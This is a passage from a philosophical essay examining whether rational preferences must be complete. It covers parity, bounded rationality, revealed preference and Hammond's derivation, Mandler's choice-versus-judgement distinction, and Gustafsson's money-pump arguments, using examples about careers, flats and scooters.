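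Raleigh is right about the logic, but a defender of gaps can say more for transitivity than that it seems central. The substitution principle is close to what indifference means. If someone regards law and music as equally desirable, and better-paid law as more desirable than law, it is hard to see how she could not regard better-paid law as more desirable than music. Some philosophers reject this. They hold that an option has value only relative to what it is compared with, so different considerations can matter in different comparisons. That may be true in some cases, but in the career case, money and love of the work matter in the same way in all three comparisons.

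A second explanation of intransitive indifference is that people cannot detect small differences. Suppose someone has a preference only when two options differ in desirability by more than some threshold. Then, without any conflict of values, music could lie between A and A+, too close to each for her to have a preference, while A+ and A are just far enough apart for her to prefer A+. But this explanation fails if we add another raise. In the earlier numerical example, she prefers a legal career with 12 units of money to one with 11, and one with 11 to one with 10. The best and worst of these must then differ by more than twice the threshold, so music cannot be within one threshold of both. Yet she has no preference between music and any of the three, which a conflict between love and money easily explains.

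If the judgements about the careers are reasonable, these considerations favour giving up completeness rather than transitivity. But one can still give the orthodox response and reject the judgements. *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* cites an experiment by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that most people would violate transitivity in hard cases, though a defender of either axiom can call these violations mistakes.

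### Parity and the sculptors

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that none of the three usual relations holds between the careers. Most philosophers would infer that the careers are incomparable, but Chang thinks that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity, and says that the two things are "on a par". Like "better than" and "equally good", parity is a positive relation, meaning that it describes how two things are related. Two things are incomparable when no positive relation holds between them.

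Chang's argument for parity, the chaining argument, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither is more creative and that, by the small-improvement argument, they are not equally creative. Now imagine a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, a very bad one. Each sculptor is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same. Mozart is plainly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable but very different artists incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth relation must hold between them.

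Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". But the claim about small changes can fail even when nothing is vague. In the career example, a tiny raise at about 6.7 units of money turns a ranked pair into an unranked one. Chang recognises such cases. If we cannot weigh one person's welfare against another's, we might call a state of affairs better only when someone gains and nobody loses. Then the welfare levels (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising the second to (10, 10) makes it better than the first. She restricts her claim to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against each other without such a rule. A multi-utility representation is a rule of this kind, with weightings in place of people, so anyone who thinks it describes hard choices correctly has a reason to reject the chaining argument.

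*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents each item as a list of numbers, one for each dimension of value, and counts two items as on a par when each is better than the other in some respect. This definition seems too broad. Talentlessi may well have been a better sculptor than Mozart, who was better at music, but Mozart was still more creative. An account of parity has to allow one item to be better overall even when it is worse in some respect.

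Whether the careers are on a par or incomparable makes little difference to completeness. Someone who regards law and music as on a par neither prefers one nor is indifferent, so her attitude violates completeness and the assumption that there are only three ways to compare things. Chang herself says that preference and indifference do not exhaust the attitudes a person can take to her options. We could write a weaker axiom that allows a fourth attitude for parity and forbids only incomparability. But this axiom would not restore the single utility function, because A and A+ could both be on a par with B for someone who prefers A+ to A.

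Parity matters more when we ask what she may do next. Chang thinks that a person can make a justified choice between two options only if they are comparable, so parity would make it possible to justify many hard choices. In later work, she argues that when the reasons given by the options don't settle the choice, a person can create further reasons by committing herself to one option. Someone who accepts maximality can welcome this account of commitment, but she doesn't need it to justify choosing law or music, since there is no option she prefers to either.

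### From the careers to her preferences

The argument so far has not distinguished what is true of the careers from what the person prefers, and these can differ. If preferring law just means judging it more worth choosing, then someone who knows that neither career is better, and that they are not equally good, would be making a mistake if she preferred one or were indifferent. On this view, incomparable values require a gap in her preferences. But we often speak of preferences that go beyond such judgements. Two friends might agree that neither career is better, yet one might prefer law and the other music, without either thinking the other is mistaken.

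The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has a model that fits the two friends. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* builds on the idea that to be good is to be a fitting object of certain attitudes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, law is better than music if and only if rationality requires everyone to prefer law. The careers are on a par if and only if it is permissible to prefer law and also permissible to prefer music.

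Rationality might permit any one or more of the four possible attitudes to a pair, which gives fifteen possible value relations. Four of the fifteen count as parity, because they permit a preference in either direction. Two of those four also permit a gap, and the other two forbid it. Only one of the fifteen requires a gap, because it permits nothing else. So knowing that two careers are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense does not settle whether a person may leave them unranked.

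The case from conflicting values has a weak point. Its defenders have good reason to say that nothing about law or music makes one particular ranking compulsory, but it doesn't follow that having no ranking is permissible. A country may have its traffic drive on the left or on the right, but leaving the matter open would be a bad idea because it would cause collisions. A defender of completeness can likewise say that either career may come first, but that a rational person must settle on some ranking. To support this, the defender needs to identify something comparable that goes wrong for a person who never decides whether she prefers law or music. It will have to come from how her preferences work together, since it doesn't come from the careers themselves.

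## The view that limited minds need not rank everything

A person can think for months about a choice between two careers and still fail to rank them. Completeness requires her to rank them, along with every pair of options she will never think about, including the remote situations that made Aumann doubt the axiom. Some philosophers and economists argue that a finite agent cannot rank every pair, or has no reason to.

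Someone looking for a flat might care about 20 features that a flat either has or lacks, such as a balcony, a lift or a parking space. These features can be combined in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Completeness requires her to rank every pair of combinations, and there are about 550 billion pairs, which would take her more than 17,000 years at one comparison a second.

She could take some shortcuts. If every feature is desirable, a flat with all of another flat's features and at least one more is better. But this settles only about 3.5 billion pairs, or 0.6% of the total. Transitivity helps much more. An efficient sorting method that relies on it would require about 20 million comparisons, which would still take her more than seven months without sleep. And a list of 20 features is a crude description of a flat, and would be an even cruder description of a possible state of the world.

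*Graph Aggregation* (2016), a paper on combining several people's rankings, treats gaps that arise in this way as a form of bounded rationality, the rationality of agents with limited information and computing power. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) attributes incompleteness partly to the effort of computation and the failure to list all the options. It argues that a theory describing people's tastes should allow for indecisiveness because we recognise it in ourselves and others.

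### The calculator reply

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that completeness requires much less than the number of pairs suggests. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one were to compare them. The flat-hunter therefore needs only a procedure that would produce an answer for any pair that came up, not 550 billion stored answers. Similarly, a calculator can add any two numbers someone enters without storing a list of sums.

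The example of the flats supports his view. Suppose she gives each feature a weight and scores each flat by adding up its weights. Any two scores can be compared, so 20 weights are enough to rank the flats in all 550 billion pairs. This works only if the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others, but it may. For example, a parking space matters less in a building next to a station. If she allows every pair of features to interact, though, she needs only 190 more weights. She would need a list of about a million values only if the value of each combination of features had nothing to do with its parts.

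This answers the objection that there are too many pairs to rank. It also means that someone who has never thought about two flats already has a preference between them if she would rank them once she compared them. Her preferences have a gap only where she would still have no ranking after comparing the options, as with the person choosing between law and music.

Her answer when comparing two options may depend on how the question is put, though. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* reports an experiment by Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000. When 104 people chose directly between the two, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead stated a cost that would make the programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their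 answers favoured the complete clean-up. Because the two groups were different people, we can't tell how any one person would have answered both questions. The results do suggest that many people lack a single stable procedure for comparing options. The calculator analogy makes it plausible that a finite mind could have complete preferences, but it isn't evidence that human minds have them.

### When the weights cost too much

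The flat-hunter's procedure needs weights, and finding them takes thought. Suppose a second bathroom is worth $400 a year to her. A balcony is worth either $300 or $500, which she considers equally likely, and she could find out which by thinking carefully about how she spends her evenings. She has to choose between two flats that are identical except that one has a balcony and the other has a second bathroom. If she picks now, she can expect a benefit of $400 from either. If she thinks first, she will take the balcony if it is worth $500 and the bathroom if it isn't, for an average benefit of $450. Thinking is therefore worth $50 to her. If she would pay more than that to avoid the time and trouble of thinking, she should just pick a flat.

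She would be sensible to leave the weight unsettled, but that alone would not give her a preference gap. She can rank the flats by their expected benefit, and on that ranking she is indifferent between them. A $10 cut in the annual rent of either would make her prefer it. The effort of thinking leaves her with a gap only if she also cannot say how likely the balcony's possible values are. There may also be no value for her to find. If nothing in her experience or aims makes a balcony worth $300 rather than $500, more thought will not help, however easy it is.

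Savage raised a related problem in 1967, in a remark that Lipman quotes in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. This is a difficulty for the calculator reply, because the procedure exists but would be foolish to use. Suppose the bet pays $10 if the digit is a 7, and the alternative is a sure $5. If the bettor treats all ten digits as equally likely, the bet is worth $1 and she prefers the $5. If she computed the digit and found a 7, she would prefer the bet. Her disposition to prefer one option therefore depends on how much work goes into comparing them, which Gustafsson's definition does not specify.

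### Deliberating about deliberation

She could try to work out how much thought a comparison deserves, but that takes thought too. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with saving for retirement. A person deciding how much to save could first decide how to work out the amount, and before that, how to choose a method. Each step takes effort. The $50 calculation above did too, and the flat-hunter could have asked whether it was worth doing. In daily life people stop somewhere, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop.

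Lipman's solution is to put the whole series into one model. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or an amount that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could also try to test the number, or buy a book of algorithms to find a better test. Lipman adds to the original options every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about them, then every way of reducing the uncertainty about those additions, and so on. He proves that the series eventually reaches a set of options to which the next step adds nothing, though this may take infinitely many steps. The person building the model has to go through the series, but the agent only has to choose what looks best from the final set.

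This solution assumes that some option looks best to the agent, or at least ties for best. If he does not rank testing the number against taking the $100, even as equal, the model needs a further rule to determine what he will do. Lipman therefore shows how an agent with limited powers of thought could still choose by a single standard, but not that such an agent must have complete preferences.

Thorstad doubts that anyone faces a decision problem as elaborate as the one at the end of such a series. He would judge each level separately, comparing acts with other acts and ways of deliberating with other ways of deliberating. On this view, it is rational to stop thinking if more thought would not be worth the effort, even if the person has not first proved this. He adds that people may face only the first few levels, because they cannot act on considerations at higher ones. This answer seems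 more realistic for someone choosing a flat.

### Complete rankings as a product of reasoning

Some economists start with the few judgements an agent has and ask how far reasoning can extend them, without assuming that she has a procedure for every pair. In *A Model of Procedural Decision Making in the Presence of Risk*, Dubra and Ok (2002) give her a core of preferences that may be highly incomplete and let her derive others using the independence axiom. For example, if she prefers a flat with a balcony to one with a second bathroom, she can infer that she prefers a 10% chance of the first flat to a 10% chance of the second.

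A similar inference works without gambles. If the features don't interact, her one judgement about balconies and bathrooms lets her rank all 262,144 pairs of flats that differ only in that one has a balcony and the other a second bathroom. But it doesn't settle whether a balcony outweighs a second bathroom and a parking space together. The preferences that Dubra and Ok's procedure generates have a multi-utility representation, so they can still leave some options unranked after every inference has been drawn.

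Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, argue for a more general limit. They build on the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning as a process that changes a person's mental states. Under some requirements of rationality, such as transitivity, a person who has certain attitudes must have a further one. They argue that reasoning can satisfy these requirements. Completeness instead requires her to have at least one of several attitudes, without specifying which, and they argue that reasoning cannot achieve this. The flat-hunter's case suggests why. A rule can take her from two preferences to a third, but if her attitudes favour neither ranking of two flats, a rule that draws out what those attitudes imply cannot rank them. If she decided to treat every balcony as worth $400, she would be creating a ranking rather than discovering one.

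### Objective and subjective rationality

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, separate the rankings that an agent can justify from those she adopts in order to act. They consider a policymaker who has to choose an environmental policy without ready-made preferences about it. For her, they write, "Well-defined preferences are the goal, not the data." It is objectively rational for her to rank X at least as high as Y if she can convince any reasonable person that, given her aims, X is at least as good. It is subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that she is wrong to do so. They allow gaps in the objective ranking but require the subjective one to be complete.

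In their model, both rankings come from the same set of probability distributions. The objective ranking is close to Bewley's, and the subjective one follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's lowest-value rule. If the policymaker has to choose between $45 and the $100 ticket on the drug trial, whose expected value ranges from $30 to $60, her objective ranking leaves the two options unranked, while her subjective ranking places the $45 higher.

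Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires that if X objectively ranks at least as high as Y, it also does so subjectively. Caution requires the subjective ranking to place a sure or merely risky option at least as high as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental but admit that Caution is extreme. Under Caution, she would take $31 rather than the ticket, though the ticket is worth more than that on nearly all her probabilities. They mention that she could instead choose one probability from the set. If she chose 0.5, she would value the ticket at $50 and keep it if offered $45. Her evidence supports both ways of completing the ranking equally well, so she has to choose between them on other grounds.

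A ranking that she adopts by default is also a weaker basis for further reasoning. Suppose she knows nothing about the drug, and treats a ticket that pays $100 if it passes as equal to a ticket that pays $100 if it fails. By independence, she should also be indifferent between the first ticket and a coin toss between the two. But the coin toss gives her an even chance of $100 whatever happens in the trial, so the lowest-value rule ranks it higher. She can reasonably reply that she never judged the tickets to be equal and only treated them that way because she had to do something, but this way of completing her preferences still violates independence. Choosing a single probability would preserve independence, but she would be relying on a number for which she has no evidence.

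The model leaves out gaps in preferences that come from tastes. It assumes that the policymaker can rank any outcomes whose probabilities she knows, which excludes a diner in a familiar restaurant who can't decide between steak and lobster. Gilboa and colleagues think their two notions of rationality could also apply to the diner, but they don't work out how she would complete her ranking.

### An excuse or a permission

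There are two ways to defend an agent who has not ranked everything. We can excuse her, which concedes that she has fallen short of a standard but explains why we should not hold it against her. Or we can argue that she is permitted to leave options unranked, so she has not fallen short at all. We can tell which defense an argument supports by imagining that she could think instantly and without effort. If a balcony has a definite value to her, she would then find that value and fill the gap in her ranking, so the time and effort thinking takes had only excused her. If it has no definite value to her, the gap would remain.

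Good reasons for not thinking about a choice may not even fully excuse the result. Thorstad describes a mother who borrows too much because more urgent problems take up her attention. He holds that she deliberated rationally but acted irrationally in taking the loan, and that her family may blame her for it. By the same reasoning, someone could be right to spend no time ranking flats and still have defective preferences.

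Gilboa and colleagues use a more lenient test, which counts behaviour as irrational for a person only if an analysis of it would embarrass her or make her want to change it. Chess players are rarely embarrassed about failing to play perfectly, because they cannot work out what perfect play would be. Similarly, if a person cannot close a gap in her preferences, the test makes the gap permissible for her, and it needs no excuse. But this permission depends on her limits. A player who could easily compute the perfect move would have reason to be embarrassed if she missed it, so the test does not show that such gaps would be acceptable in an ideal agent.

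Someone might also say that she need not rank options she will almost certainly never face. Gustafsson would reject this, because he holds that whether a person is rational should not depend on the situation she happens to be in. His money-pump arguments are meant to show that her gaps would force her into an irrational choice in some possible situation. If they would, it doesn't matter how unlikely that situation is. The small chance of facing the options would explain why she hadn't ranked them, but would not make her preferences rational.

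Showing that gaps in preferences are no fault even in an ideal agent requires a reason unrelated to the effort of thinking. Raz's appeal to conflicting values is one such reason, and a lack of evidence about probabilities is another. An agent with unlimited computing power could calculate any digit of π, but that power would not enable her to work out how likely an untested drug is to pass its trial, or how much money would make up for giving up music.

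## The view that completeness is trivially true because everyone must choose

The person who cannot rank law and music will still end up doing something. On one view, that is enough to give her a ranking, because preferring an option just means choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Whichever job she takes, she ranks it at least as high as the other. Since a person facing two options always does something, on this view she ranks every pair.

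She could let the deadline pass, but that is a third option, and we could learn how she ranks the first two by making the third unbearable. *Non-transitivity with no irrationality* (2007), a blog post about the economist Michael Mandler's work, gives the example of shocking people unless they take one option or the other. Most pairs of options never come up, but the view only needs a fact about what she would do if they did. In *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, an online discussion about the utility functions of AI systems, the original poster asks how anyone could compare a world whose only food is peach ice cream with a world in which Shakespeare never existed. One commenter replies that if a real system has to choose, "it's going to do something".

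### From purchases to pairs

This way of understanding preference comes from economics. Peter Hammond's *Rationality in Economics* describes how theorists in the 1930s stopped explaining demand by measurable amounts of satisfaction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting with what consumers buy and asking whether their purchases are consistent with maximising some ranking. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she ranks the first at least as high. Hammond thinks this left economists with a much weaker concept of rationality, which requires little more than consistency.

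Purchases alone do not reveal a complete ranking. If a shopper buys the best basket she can afford, we learn nothing about how she ranks two baskets she never buys. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow simplified the theory by supposing that the agent could face any finite menu, including every pair of options. The ranking is then complete as long as she always chooses something. In *Ensemble prospectism*, Kaivanto (2017) is therefore right that revealed preference does not by itself imply completeness. We must also assume that the agent could face every pair of options.

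The economist Murray Rothbard went further, holding in a passage quoted in *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* (2005) that every choice shows a definite preference and that no action can show indifference. On this view, someone choosing between two jobs strictly prefers whichever she takes. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) objects that this cannot be right when two actions are equally good, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. The more moderate view is that a choice reveals only a weak preference, which allows for ties.

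### Hammond's derivation

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived a complete and transitive ranking from conditions on behaviour. He considered a rule that names the acceptable moves at every choice point of a decision tree, which is a diagram of successive choices and their consequences. The rule has to satisfy three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it covers every finite decision tree.
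- Consistency: at any choice point, it names the same moves whether the tree starts there or that point comes partway through a larger tree.
- Consequentialism: the consequences it allows depend only on which consequences are available, and not on the shape of the tree.

Such a rule picks out a set C(F) of acceptable consequences from any menu F. Hammond defines a revealed preference relation R on which x R y when x is in C({x, y}), that is, when x is acceptable and the only alternative is y. There is always at least one acceptable move under the rule, so C({x, y}) contains x, y or both, and R is therefore complete.

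Grilo's (2026) forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which has the same title as the paper, makes this assumption explicit. It presents an AI-written summary in plain language, which Hammond called very good. According to the summary, the rule always selects at least one option, and Hammond built this into the framework rather than arguing for it. So he derives completeness from nothing more basic than the premise that some option is always acceptable.

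Transitivity is harder to derive. Hammond's short proof in *Rationality in Economics* considers a menu F containing a and b, and a tree in which the agent either takes some other option from F at once or moves on to a choice between a and b. By consequentialism, she may end up with exactly the options that would be acceptable in a single choice from F. So if a is acceptable in F, she may move on and take a, and by consistency a is also acceptable when she faces only a and b. If b is acceptable in that smaller choice too, she may move on and take b, so b must be acceptable in F.

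Let F contain only a, b and c, and suppose that a R b and b R c. At least one of the three is acceptable in F. If c is acceptable, so is b, because b R c. If b is acceptable, so is a, because a R b. So a is acceptable in F, and it remains acceptable when c is the only alternative, which means that a R c.

This part of the theorem does restrict someone with preference gaps. Let A again be the legal career, A+ the same career with better pay, and B music. If she follows maximality, then A R B and B R A+, but she would never take A over A+, so R is not transitive and she must break one of Hammond's conditions. Suppose she can take A+ now or move on to a choice between A and B. If she moves on and treats both as acceptable, she violates consequentialism, because she may end up with A, which she would have rejected if she had faced all three at once. If she refuses A because she has passed up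 A+, she violates consistency, because she would have accepted A in a choice between A and B alone.

Hammond objects that the second policy would require her to remember the options she had passed up, perhaps including some from before the decision tree began. This objection is serious, but it depends on how her choices should fit together over time, and the mere fact that she must choose doesn't support it.

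Even if she met all three conditions, the theorem would establish only a fact about R. Hammond (1992) writes in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* that his theory proves, rather than assumes, that behaviour must reveal an ordering. A commenter on Grilo's post objected that this shows only that we can represent someone's behaviour as if their preferences were complete. The commenter wanted to know whether people should have complete preferences when they compare their options, and Grilo agreed that the theorem does not show that they should. Like the cocoa drinker who adopts a rule for ordering drinks, she could settle all career choices by weighting love and money equally and still have gaps in her preferences.

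### Picking without being indifferent

When Hammond's rule accepts both options, R counts them as tied. But a person can accept both without regarding them as equally good. *Picking vs. Choosing*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses a paper in which the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. In their sense, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine what she takes. Ullmann-Margalit describes someone who may take one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones and would rather have one than none. No preference determines which sweet he takes, so he picks one.

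Someone who is indifferent between two sweets can just pick one, and so can someone with a preference gap. The person deciding between law and music might toss a coin, as the person choosing a sweet might. We can't tell the two cases apart from a single choice, though we could with the sweetening test. So if she takes the legal job, that doesn't show that she judged law at least as good as music.

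Mandler doubts that indifference is common. In the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, he describes two people deciding on a film, each of whom asks the other to choose because he or she is "indifferent". With the smooth preferences found in economics textbooks, exact ties would be a fluke, yet conversations like this are common. Mandler concludes that such people often cannot rank the films. Some may just be polite, or not care enough to think about it, but few are likely to have found an exact tie.

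### What triviality costs

If whatever a person does counts as satisfying completeness, nobody can violate it, and we cannot use it to criticise anyone. Someone who takes the legal job after months of indecision still satisfies completeness. A critic who thinks she should have made up her mind about the two careers must be appealing to some other standard, which the critic has yet to defend.

The axiom could still be useful for describing behaviour. One commenter in *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* says that a real system will do something, and calls completeness "more of a model foundation", needed before we can ask whether preferences are transitive. Another suggests counting a random choice, or a failure to decide in time, as indifference. This makes completeness hold, but he warns that any real agent will violate some of the other axioms.

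The career example shows how easily transitivity can fail. With music held fixed, there are eight whole-number salaries, from 7 to 14, at which she cannot rank law against music. Suppose she tosses a fair coin at each salary, and we treat the result as a strict preference. She always prefers better-paid law to worse-paid law, so her preferences will be transitive only if, once the coin lands on law at one salary, it lands on law at every higher salary. Only 9 of the 256 possible sequences meet this condition, so the preferences we infer from her choices will be intransitive about 96% of the time. Treating each result as a weak preference wouldn't help, because choosing law at one salary and music at a higher one would still conflict with her preference for better-paid law.

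### Mandler's two readings

She could try to avoid this by choosing less haphazardly, but Mandler argues that even sensible ways of choosing can produce intransitivity. His chapter *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) is subtitled "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both". He returned to the subject in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). His argument depends on distinguishing preferences as judgements about what would leave the person better off from preferences as patterns of choice.

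*Non-transitivity with no irrationality* illustrates this with a scooter, a bicycle and a car. Suppose a woman thinks the scooter is more comfortable and cleaner than the car. The bicycle is cleaner than either but less comfortable, and she has no settled view of how much comfort is worth giving up. When she can't rank two options, she keeps the one she already has. On the choice reading, she weakly prefers X to Y if she sometimes takes X when Y is available, and strictly prefers X if she always does.

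| Pair | What she does | Choice reading | Judgement reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter and car | Always takes the scooter | Prefers the scooter | Prefers the scooter |
| Bicycle and scooter | Keeps whichever she has | Indifferent | Preference gap |
| Car and bicycle | Keeps whichever she has | Indifferent | Preference gap |

On the choice reading, her preferences are complete because she always chooses one of the options. But they are not transitive, because she weakly prefers the car to the bicycle and the bicycle to the scooter, yet strictly prefers the scooter to the car. On the judgement reading, her only ranking is of the scooter above the car, so her preferences are incomplete but do not violate transitivity.

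This makes it hard to defend both axioms at once. The fact that she must choose supports completeness on the choice reading, while transitivity is most plausible as a condition on judgements about what is better. Someone who combines these defences uses "preference" in two different senses. A defender of both axioms who adopts the judgement reading throughout has to explain why she must reach a verdict about the bicycle and the scooter, and one who adopts the choice reading has to explain what is wrong with keeping what she has.

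Mandler thinks nothing is wrong with it. He judges her choices by the outcomes they lead to, and her habit prevents the trades that would take her from the scooter to the bicycle and then to the car. Bewley's inertia rule works the same way. *Choices without preferences* (2025) extends this kind of explanation to other habits that psychologists have treated as anomalies, such as the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already invested in it. The explanation is less helpful when she has nothing to keep, as with two new job offers, because the habit then gives her no way to choose.

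A defender of the choice reading could restore transitivity by saying that the chooser's preferences change with what she owns, so that she prefers whichever of the scooter and the bicycle she already has. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents. Many claims about preferences then become impossible to test, and we can no longer say whether her decisions make her better or worse off.

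A similar problem arises if we count preferences separately for each way of describing the options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* grants that completeness may be justified when researchers restrict preferences to choices in a narrow setting. But it also cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two programmes for fighting an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. Their choices changed predictably depending on whether the experimenters described the same results as lives saved or as deaths. A person might have a complete ranking under each description and still have no preference between the programmes themselves.

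### Gaps that never show

A behaviourist can accept the distinction between choice and judgement and still ask why a gap should matter if it makes no difference to what anyone does. Mandler describes economists who similarly respond to evidence against the standard theory by saying that only behaviour matters, whatever we call rational. The objection has some force because, as Gustafsson pointed out, relabelling every case of indifference as a gap would make practically no difference to an agent.

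However, many gaps would affect people's choices. The woman with the scooter keeps what she has when the alternative is a bicycle but always gives up a car for a scooter, and no complete, transitive ranking that stays the same whatever she owns would produce both habits. So even if the behaviourist is right, it is an empirical question which patterns people's choices follow. Researchers have developed tests for this, including Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* If a person's or machine's choices never showed a pattern like the woman's, a behaviourist would have good reason to model that agent with complete preferences.

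Even then, the gap could matter when we evaluate what happens to the agent. In his *Introduction*, Mandler notes that people who cannot rank their options may not regard the one they take as better, which makes it harder to determine what compensation they are owed. Suppose the person who weights love and money equally takes a job in law with 11 units of money, and a new regulation then forces her into music. Her choices imply that she has suffered a loss and that one unit of money would exactly compensate for it. But by her own judgement she was no better off in law, and she does not regard the payment as restoring anything. If the behaviourist replies that she could tell us this, and that speaking is also behaviour, then the gap does show up in her behaviour.

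## The view that gaps are irrational because they can be exploited

Defenders of completeness still need to explain what goes wrong for a person who never ranks law and music. One answer is that she could lose money by following her preferences, even if she knew every offer in advance. Gustafsson develops this answer most fully in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness matters most to the project because the book's arguments for the other axioms assume it.

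### How circular preferences force a payment

The simplest money pumps exploit circular preferences. In a 1955 example, a new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he likes better. After three swaps, he has his original contract back and has lost $60.

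As it stands, the example proves little. Losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality, so the example can show that the professor is irrational only if he knows the dean's whole plan in advance. But then he can use backward induction, predicting his later choices and using those predictions to decide what to do now. He would make the first swap and refuse the second.

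Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first invites the professor to pay a small fee, keep the full professorship and end the matter. If he refuses, he can have the associate professorship. If he refuses that too, he must choose between the assistant professorship and the full one. He can foresee that he would take the assistant professorship at that last choice, so he would accept the associate professorship one step earlier. He can foresee that as well, so he pays the fee at the start, because he prefers the full professorship minus the fee to the associate professorship. He could have kept his contract for nothing by refusing every offer. This is a forcing money pump, because his preferences rationally require him to take each losing step.

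### A pump that only permits the loss

The person choosing between law and music doesn't have circular preferences, so it is harder to make her pay. Suppose she has an offer from a law firm, and a recruiter proposes that she give it up for a choice between a place in an orchestra and the same law job minus a $1 fee. A dollar doesn't help her rank the careers, so she has a preference gap between law and music with or without the fee.

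Since she doesn't prefer law to music, it seems she may trade the law offer for the music one. It seems she may then trade music for law minus $1, because she doesn't prefer music to that either. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the law offer she started with and one dollar less.

But nothing forces her to do both. She could keep the law offer, or give it up and join the orchestra. In the second case the recruiter has swapped one job for another and may have gained nothing. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the pump implausible as a scheme for exploiting people. A variant from Hammond goes a little further. Her first move leads either to a choice between music and law minus $1, or to a choice between law and music minus $1. In both cases she is free to pay $1 for a job she could have had for nothing, but she can also take the other job, which carries no fee.

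Mandler treats this kind of vulnerability as a sign of a gap rather than a defect in the person who has one. According to *Economics without Preferences* (2025), preferences are incomplete when trading unranked options makes a harmful sequence of trades possible. Someone who accepts this can agree that the recruiter's offer is risky for her and still think her preferences are fine. To show otherwise, Gustafsson needs a series of offers in which she has to pay.

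### The case for precaution

He reaches this conclusion by asking which of her two choices would be the mistake if she ended up with law minus $1. He thinks the pair of choices is irrational because she knowingly paid for what she could have kept. If her beliefs and preferences are not to blame, at least one of the choices must be. It can't be the second, since by then the free law offer is gone and she has no preference between law minus $1 and music. So the mistake was giving up the law offer. That is also the choice she would regret, because she turned down something she prefers to what she now has.

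So far, this counts against her only if she goes on to pay. In earlier work, Gustafsson accepted that limit and held that giving up the law offer would have been fine if she had then taken music. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens afterwards. He now thinks that if giving up the law offer is irrational when she later pays, it is irrational whatever she does later.

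This leads to a rule of precaution. She should not give up an option for a later choice that could leave her with a worse version of it, unless she would prefer the other option in that choice to the worse version. The rule has some appeal even without the argument for it, because giving up the law offer could get her something worse than law but nothing she prefers to it.

Gustafsson's argument is less appealing if she is certain what she would choose, for example because she always breaks ties in favour of music. Giving up the law offer is then just a way of getting into the orchestra, which she doesn't rank below law. Gustafsson replies that he assumed nothing about what she expects, so her certainty makes no difference. Her habit would block the argument only if departing from it would be irrational, and he denies that it would be.

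### The pump that forces a payment

A person who follows the rule of precaution keeps her law offer, and the recruiter gets nothing. But the recruiter can exploit her if she follows the same rule in a longer series of up to four offers, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. She starts with the law job and knows the whole series.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
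| 1 | Law minus $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Law minus $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Music | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Music minus $1 | She keeps law and pays nothing |

She prefers either job with a smaller fee to the same job with a larger one, and she has a preference gap between every version of law and every version of music. Backward induction starts from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, she doesn't rank music minus $1 against law, so she might accept or refuse.
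2. At offer 3, accepting gets her music. Refusing might leave her with music minus $1, which is worse, or with law, which she doesn't prefer to music. Precaution therefore requires her to accept.
3. At offer 2, accepting gets her law minus $2. Refusing gets her music, since she would accept offer 3. She doesn't rank these, so she might do either.
4. At offer 1, accepting gets her law minus $1. Refusing might leave her with law minus $2, which is worse, or with music, which she doesn't prefer to law minus $1. Precaution requires her to accept.

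So she pays a dollar at the start, although refusing all four offers would have left her with the law job and her dollar. Someone who ranked every option wouldn't have this problem. If she preferred law, she would refuse every offer and keep the law job, and if she preferred music, she would wait for offer 3. If she were indifferent, she could end up with either job, but she would never pay the dollar, because a dollar would be enough to break the tie.

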